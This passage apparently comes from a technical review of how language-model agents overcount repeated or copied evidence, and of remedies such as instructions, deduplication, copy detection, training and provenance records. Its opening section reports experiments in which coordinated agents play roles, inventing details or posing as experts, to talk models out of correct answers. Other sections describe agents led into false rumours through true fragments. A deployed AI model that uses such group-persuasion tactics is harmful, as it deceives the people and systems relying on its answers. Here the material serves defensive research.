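The researchers asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first alone, then again after a conversation in which other agents followed instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. In some conversations these agents had no special roles. In others, five agents worked together: one introduced the false answer, one invented supporting details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one raised doubts before giving in.

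After a conversation with the ordinary group, models abandoned between 15% (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 69% (Qwen3-32B) of the answers they had got right. The five-role group was more persuasive for most models. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct answers after talking with the ordinary group and 31% after talking with the five-role group.

To test memory, the researchers condensed the conversation into a short summary and asked the question again with only the summary in the prompt. With a summary of the ordinary conversation, GPT-5 gave up 3% of its correct answers. GPT-4o gave up 37%, down from 46% straight after the conversation, while Llama-3.1-8B gave up 85%, up from 62%. So a summary in memory can preserve a false claim, weaken it or strengthen it, depending on the model. The results for the five-role group are unreliable, because the published rates of errors and abandoned answers contradict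 each other for several models.

For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one ordinary agent overturned about 37% of correct answers and seven overturned about 56%, so the first agent had about twice the effect of the next six combined. Adding more agents made little difference. With the role-playing group, the effect peaked at six agents and then fell, and in groups of nine or more the models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, well-coordinated group looked suspicious to the models.

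These conversations are not a clean test of double counting. The agents presented new arguments and invented details instead of restating one note, and the model could not know that they were all following the same instructions. If seven agents had reached the same answer independently, a model that was often wrong on its own would have been right to reconsider.

Instructing GPT-4o to start from its own knowledge cut the share of abandoned answers from 46% to 18%. Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of successful resistance to the group, but it then rejected the group even when the group was right, giving up 38.5% of its correct answers in conversations that supported them. Adding examples of useful advice to the training reduced that to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims.

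A group can agree on the wrong answer even when nobody repeats or invents evidence. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models jurors who disclose evidence only when they disagree with the majority. Suppose two agents each hold two different records in favour of a claim and one against it, and the record against is the same for both. A third agent holds two other records against the claim. In total, the group has four records for the claim and three against. The first two agents outvote the third, which then shares its records. Each of the first two now has two records for the claim and three against, so all three agents reject it. Every agent counted its records correctly, but the first two never shared their records in favour. A shared memory can mislead in the same way if agents write to it mainly when they object to something.

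### Larger populations of agents

None of these studies measured a large deployed population. The Memory Echo experiment followed one agent with six write-backs, the admission benchmark used six agents for six rounds, and the conversations involved about ten agents at most. Li, Yao and colleagues also point out that they planted the false notes, so their results don't show how often such notes arise in ordinary use.

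More agents will probably produce more restatements of a popular entry, but how many depends on the model. The counts of 9 and 182 false entries came from teams of the same size with the same sources. Each team in the benchmark used only one model, but a deployed population may use several. Different models might catch each other's errors, or they might make the same ones because they learned from similar text.

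The effect on a single reader is limited because a search returns a limited number of records. OpenAI's file search, for example, adds at most 20 chunks to a prompt by default. If all 20 restated one note and the reader counted them as independent, it would put the odds at about 238,000 to 1 when they should be less than 2 to 1. A thousand more restatements would not raise those odds, since the reader would never see them, but they would make it harder for a correction to reach the prompt, because the correction would have to rank above nearly all of them.

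## Whether instructions, deduplication or training correct the count

Developers can try to keep a model from double counting evidence by instructing or training it not to, by removing or grouping repeated records before it reads them, or by recording where each claim came from. These methods need different information and can introduce different mistakes.

| Remedy | What it needs | What can go wrong |
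|---|---|---|
| Instruction to count each source once | Labels showing which reports share a source | The model discards what later reports add |
| Removal of identical text | Only the text | Restatements remain |
| Merging by meaning | A threshold for how similar two reports must be | Independent reports that agree become one |
| Inferring copying from shared errors | The sources' answers to many earlier questions | A common misconception looks like copying |
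| Training | Examples with known origins | The model learns to ignore real corroboration |
| Provenance records | Every step a claim passed through | Records are incomplete or wrong |

### Telling the model how to count

Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of each answer's sources and to ignore repetition when choosing between answers. This moved the models back towards the government source. The effect was larger when one user's table appeared twice than when two users each supplied a table, which is sensible because a second user might have separate information. In most cases, however, the instruction did not restore the ranking of sources that the models had followed without repetition.

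The warning did not specify how much to discount a repeat. Shao and colleagues gave a stricter instruction in their artificial worlds, where two sources each issue three reports. They kept all six reports in the prompt but told the model to use only the earliest from each source, treat it as correct with its stated probability of 0.65, and ignore the other two.

The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the model's probability and the exact posterior. The gain in the table is the average error without the instruction minus the average error with it, so a negative gain means the instruction made the answers worse. An answer matched the rule if it was within 0.001 of the rule's value.

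| Model | Answers that matched the rule, dependence 0 | Gain, dependence 0 | Gain, dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | −0.0440 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | −0.0441 | 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | −0.0295 | +0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | +0.0140 | +0.003 |

Opus 5.5 and Sol perfectly followed the instruction to count each source once, and they lost the most accuracy. The rule is exact only at full dependence, where a source's later reports add nothing. Suppose instead that the dependence is 0, the starting probability is 0.5, and six reports carrying two source labels are all 1. The reports are independent, so the correct probability is 0.976, but counting each source once leaves two reports and gives 0.775. Both models were almost always right without the instruction, so following it could only move them away from the correct answer.

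A loss of 0.044 is substantial. Because the reports are noisy, even the exact posterior has an average squared error of 0.133 against the true state at this level of dependence, and the instruction added about a third to that.

Haiku followed the rule about as often at full dependence (729 of 744 worlds) as at zero dependence, so the rate of following it doesn't explain why the instruction hurt at zero dependence and helped at full dependence. Without the instruction, Haiku's error rose from 0.0139 at zero dependence to 0.0312 at full dependence, because it overweighted agreeing reports most when they deserved the least weight. With the instruction, its error fell from 0.0434 to 0.0010, and both values are close to the error of the rule itself. The instruction still hurt slightly at a dependence of 0.3 (−0.0066) and helped at 0.6 (+0.0095).

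Luna improved without following the rule. In 164 of the 165 worlds where its answer matched, the rule's answer was the same as the starting probability, which Luna often gave anyway. In the other 415 worlds, it matched the rule once. An identity explains how its answers could still improve. If q is the model's answer, f is the rule's answer and b is the exact posterior, then

(q − b)² = (f − b)² + (q − f)² + 2(q − f)(f − b)

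The first term on the right is the rule's error, which averaged 0.0441. The second is the model's departure from the rule, which averaged 0.0341 for Luna. The last term is negative when the departures are towards the correct answer, and it averaged −0.0134 for Luna. The total was 0.0648, down from 0.0789 without the instruction. Luna had been giving the reports too little weight, and the instruction increased that weight somewhat.

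Shao and colleagues treat these comparisons between individual models as descriptive, not as formal tests, but following the rule and improving accuracy also did not always go together in the two open-weight models they added. Qwen2.5-32B matched the rule in only 169 of 2,976 worlds, but the instruction reduced its error at every level of dependence. Gemma 3 27B matched the rule in 13 worlds, and its gain from the instruction ranged from −0.0255 at zero dependence to +0.0429 at full dependence.

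Part of the harm comes from using each source's earliest report. If a source reports 0, 1 and 1, in that order, it supports 1 overall, but the rule counts it as support for 0. Taking the majority of each source's three reports avoids this. Calculating the average errors of such rules doesn't require querying any model.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
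| Count every report in full | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

At a dependence of 0.3, counting every report in full is less than half as bad as keeping only the earliest, so double counting is sometimes the smaller mistake. The majority rule is better than both at dependences of 0.3 and 0.6, but the researchers haven't yet tested it as an instruction to a model.

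They did test a milder note, which explained that copies add nothing and that a source's other reports add an amount that depends on how they arose. It told the models to avoid counting them too much or too little. For the four closed models, this note never raised the average error by more than 0.0002. But it helped much less than the stricter instruction where a model needed help. It reduced Haiku's error at full dependence by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the stricter instruction.

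### Grouping records before the model reads them

If a system removes or groups copies, it doesn't have to rely on the model to follow an instruction about them. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, where the repeated tables were identical. They expect deduplication to be harder with real documents, and they think a filter that ignores who supplied each document would be inappropriate.

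Liu and colleagues tested several filters on their invented product texts. Exact matching and MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share, both failed to detect any shared origin among the four texts based on one campaign brief. Comparing embeddings correctly distinguished sets of texts with one origin from sets with four, but the researchers had built the texts from regular templates and treat this result only as a basic check. On the revenue memos Bara used, no similarity threshold avoided both missing shared origins and grouping independent memos together.

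Merging reports by meaning can also remove independent corroboration, the evidence that matters most. In the battery case, the university laboratory and the taxi company both report that the battery keeps 90% of its capacity. A filter that keeps one report per meaning would discard one of these reports, even though they come from independent sources.

Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of grouping error affects a model. They gave four small models evidence on disputed questions, with 160 words in favour of one side. In one test, the words came from a single document, which the prompt presented either as one record or, wrongly, as four. In the other, they came from four separate items of evidence, which the prompt presented either as four records or, wrongly, as one. The words and their order stayed the same.

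Splitting one document into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four items into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Merging records that should stay separate can therefore distort an answer about as much as failing to merge duplicates.

Four records also have more headings and labels than one, which could account for part of the effect. The researchers controlled for this by giving every prompt the same length and six labelled slots, some of them empty. The 16 effects then ranged from 0.6 to 13.3 points. All were in the expected direction, but four weren't clearly different from zero.

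With the invented product texts, the direction varied between models. The table gives the changes in percentage points, using the six-slot format.

| Model | Influence gained by splitting one origin into four records | Influence lost by merging four origins into one record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.46 | −4.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.66 | 5.39 |
| Phi-4-mini | 27.44 | 15.73 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.44 | 3.02 |

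In three of these models, correct grouping would remove the unearned influence a brief gains from appearing as four records instead of one. In Mistral-7B, though, the same brief had slightly more influence as one record than as four. Qwen3-8B's figure of −4.25 is the average of +41.43 with the records in their original order and −49.92 with the order reversed, so even perfect grouping would leave this model's answers heavily dependent on their order.

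A system must also decide what to keep from each group. When Liu and colleagues expanded a record from 40 words of a document to 160, the probability of the answer it supported rose by 3 to 30 points. They therefore recommend combining a group's distinct content into one record instead of keeping one passage and deleting the rest. Keeping one passage per source may partly explain why accuracy fell when a similar filter ran on an agent's memory.

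A system can find the right number of groups and still put the wrong passages together. Suppose two of four passages come from the battery manufacturer and two from the laboratory. If the system pairs each of the manufacturer's passages with one of the laboratory's, it finds two groups, but neither corresponds to a source.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a system that adds up one contribution per group, where each contribution is between −B and B. A wrong grouping can change the total by at most B times the number of groups that appear in only one of the two groupings. In the battery example, two correct groups and two wrong ones fail to match, so the error can reach 4B. Merging all four passages into one group leaves three unmatched groups and a limit of 3B. The grouping with the correct count can therefore do more damage. (This is a limit on the system that prepares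 the evidence, and a language model's answer may respond more or less strongly.)

### Inferring who copied whom

Mistakes that two sources have shared in the past can reveal copying even when their wording differs. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) based a method on this idea in the database paper *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Independent sources rarely give the same wrong answer, because a question has many possible wrong answers. Agreement on the true answer is weak evidence of copying, since there is only one and accurate sources will often both give it.

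In a simple version of their model, each source is wrong with probability ε, and each question has n equally likely wrong answers. A copier takes its answer from the other source with probability c and otherwise answers independently. The table uses ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8. The last column is the probability if one source copies divided by the probability if both are independent.

| Answers from the two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
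|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | (1 − ε)² = 0.640 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | ε²/n = 0.004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.161 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.071 | × 0.2 |

One shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared correct answer barely changes them. If the regional newspaper and the technology site printed the same wrong weight for a car, that would be as much evidence of copying as about 20 specifications they both got right.

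The method then reduces the votes of likely copiers. If the newspaper copies the trade magazine with probability 0.9, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source, the chance that the newspaper reached a given answer independently is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. It therefore gets 0.28 of a vote when the magazine gives the same answer.

The method works in rounds because nobody knows at first which answers are wrong. It takes a vote, uses the winning answers to estimate how accurate the sources are and whether they copy each other, then reweights the sources and votes again. It repeats this until the results settle. If many sources copied the same mistake, the first vote may select it, and later rounds then have to correct it.

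This approach needs many questions that the same sources have answered, which a single search for battery tests won't return. It can also misclassify a widespread misconception as copying, because a misconception makes one wrong answer more likely than the others. This may affect the count only mildly, since sources that share a misconception make dependent errors even if neither copied the other.

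With agents, developers can measure directly how much evidence the agents share. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports 20 separate runs of a research agent on 830 questions. For an average pair of runs, the documents that both retrieved made up 17.8% of all the documents that either retrieved. With this overlap in place of ρ, the formula of Clemen and Winkler gives

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.178) ≈ 4.6

so the 20 runs were worth fewer than five independent ones. The figure is rough, because document overlap isn't the same as correlation between errors. Runs of the same model may misread different documents in the same way, which would make them worth even less.

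According to Shao and colleagues, *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous submission to the 2027 ICLR conference, combines agents' answers outside the model and allows for overlap between the documents they retrieved. This avoids relying on the model's weighting, but agents that read different rewrites of one press release would still appear to have separate evidence unless the system traced the rewrites back to that release.

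### Training a model to count differently

Schuster and colleagues also tried to train repetition bias out of Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model and trained a second copy to imitate its answers to prompts without repetition, even when one table in the second copy's own prompt appeared twice. The quantity that training minimised, called the loss, had two parts:

loss = 0.2 × D(original, trained without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, trained with repetition)

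Here "original" is the frozen model's probabilities without repetition, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first part discourages changes to ordinary answers, and the second discourages any response to the repeated table. The researchers then trained for another 200 steps on the first part alone.

The training data came from 12 invented subjects with newspapers and named people as sources. The tests used 361 other subjects with government agencies and social media users. With a prompt that told the model to consider credibility, the effect of repeating an unsourced table against a government table fell 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. Without repetition, the preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, about 72.5% of its original size. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell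 78.3%, but the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

These figures show the combined effect of training and the credibility prompt, not the effect of each. The training also taught the model to ignore a repeated table, but none of the examples added a second report from an independent source, so they didn't show how much weight such a report deserves. After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users who shared one table. That is right only if the second user copied the first rather than finding the information separately.

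Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models on reports that relay an earlier observation and reports that add a new one. Their October preprint uses invented yes-or-no questions. Each prompt gives the sources' past records and links every report to the report it came from.

How much a new observation should change the odds depends on the source's record. If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, its first observation should multiply the odds by (c + 1)/(w + 1), so a source with seven right answers and one wrong answer multiplies them by 4. Relaying that observation should leave the odds unchanged, however many people pass it on.

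Huang and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The basic method gave the models correct probabilities for seven prompts about each question. The full method also penalized inconsistent answers to related prompts. A relay should leave the answer unchanged, a new observation should move it by the correct amount regardless of earlier relays, and the order of the reports shouldn't matter. The table shows errors on the log-odds scale, averaged over three training runs.

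| | Qwen3-4B, basic | Qwen3-4B, full | Phi-4-mini, basic | Phi-4-mini, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in responding to new evidence | 0.682 | 0.401 | 0.746 | 0.414 |
| Change after eight relays | 1.012 | 0.088 | 1.108 | 0.118 |

With basic training, eight relays that contained no new evidence still shifted Qwen3-4B by the equivalent of a change in probability from 0.50 to 0.73. With full training, the equivalent change was from 0.50 to 0.52.

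A model could avoid counting relayed reports as new evidence by ignoring every new report. To check for this, Huang and colleagues used pairs of prompts whose last report had the same author and content but was described as either a relay or a new observation. They estimated the difference in each model's responses to the two as a fraction of the correct difference. Full training raised this fraction from 0.03 to 0.78 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.07 to 0.77 in Phi-4-mini. Both models still responded to new observations about as accurately as they had after basic training, so they had learned to discount relays specifically.

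The comparison probably favours the full method, because the seven prompts in the basic training appear to contain no relays, whereas the full method used 13 prompts per question, including some with relays. Training on the correct probabilities for relays, without the consistency penalties, would show how much the penalties contribute. The full method also made the models' individual probabilities slightly less accurate on the seven basic kinds of prompt, though well within a limit the researchers had set beforehand.

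In a further test, the researchers simulated people who repeated a model's conclusion back to it, more often when the model was confident. Full training reduced the resulting drift in all six pairs of trained models. The prompts still stated where every report came from, and a short program could calculate every correct answer from that information. The study doesn't test whether the training carries over to ordinary documents, where it would be most useful because the origins are known but a program can't easily turn the text into probabilities.

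### Keeping a record of where claims came from

Most of these remedies work better if the system has a record of where its reports came from. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes a way to keep one, based on how Muslim scholars judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Those scholars wanted a complete list of the people who had passed a report on, and they assessed each person's honesty and precision.

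In Raja's framework, every claim carries a chain of the sources, programs and models that have handled it. Each member of the chain has a grade for each subject, and the chain gets the grade of its weakest member. Other chains that support the same claim can raise its grade only if they are independent. The three battery articles would not qualify, because all their chains begin with the manufacturer. A separate check looks for conflicts between the claim and established knowledge. The system then uses the claim, sends it to a human reviewer or quarantines it.

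Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, and it quarantined every claim whose chain included a rejected source. This confirms that the software applies its rule, but how well the rule works depends on the grades. Raja also used audits to estimate the grades of four sources and recovered three. The audits missed the source with the highest fault rate because it appeared too rarely in the calibration data to get a grade, so they may miss other rare sources that a system needs to catch.

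The upgrade for independent chains also worked on three collections of text. But with the content check used in the test, the framework never accepted more than 4.8% of the claims, so Raja couldn't complete a fair comparison with a simpler method. The results don't show that graded chains produce better answers. The test also didn't measure whether a language model gives copies less weight when it can see a graded chain.

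A record of original documents can also omit the step that introduced an error. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read a shared feed and accepted false rumours based on true fragments. The agents relied on the same unverified connection between the fragments. A judge that could consult the original material still accepted the rumours more than half the time, and so did a majority vote. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that later agents don't mistake a repeated inference for separate evidence.

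### What to measure before choosing a remedy

A developer should first test the model with and without correct source labels. If the model weighs reports well only with labels, the system needs better provenance more than an instruction or training. If the model still double counts with labels, grouping the records outside the model is a better remedy to try. The model's existing error also limits how much any remedy can help. Opus 5.5 had almost no error in the artificial worlds, so an instruction could hardly help it there.

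The developer also needs to know how often retrieved reports share an origin and how closely they depend on it. The count-once instruction made Haiku's results 0.0295 worse when a source's reports were independent and 0.0302 better when they were fully dependent. If every case were one of these two kinds, the instruction would help on average only if at least about half were fully dependent. The developer could estimate that share by tracing a random sample of search results to their origins by hand.

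The same sample can show how well a filter works. False splits (copies treated as independent reports) and false merges (independent reports treated as copies) need separate counts, because a filter that removes nearly all copies could have high overall accuracy even if it also deletes real corroboration. The test should therefore include independent reports that agree, as well as copies and restatements.

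Finally, the developer can run the model with and without the remedy on questions whose answers are known. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false:

gain = average of [(probability without remedy − outcome)² − (probability with remedy − outcome)²]

On average, the gain measured against outcomes equals the gain measured against the exact posterior, so the test works even when nobody can calculate the correct probability. It needs more questions, however, because outcomes add noise. Shao and colleagues suggest adopting an instruction only if the whole confidence interval for the gain is above a margin large enough to justify the extra tokens it uses.

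The test needs to use the same answer format as the finished system, because a result for one prompt may not hold for another. In the artificial worlds, one sentence telling Haiku not to show its reasoning sharply reduced the number of exact answers. A commercial model can also change without notice, and Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison at regular intervals. In their study, a comparison of this kind took 5,952 requests per model, which would have cost less than $81 even for Opus 5.5.
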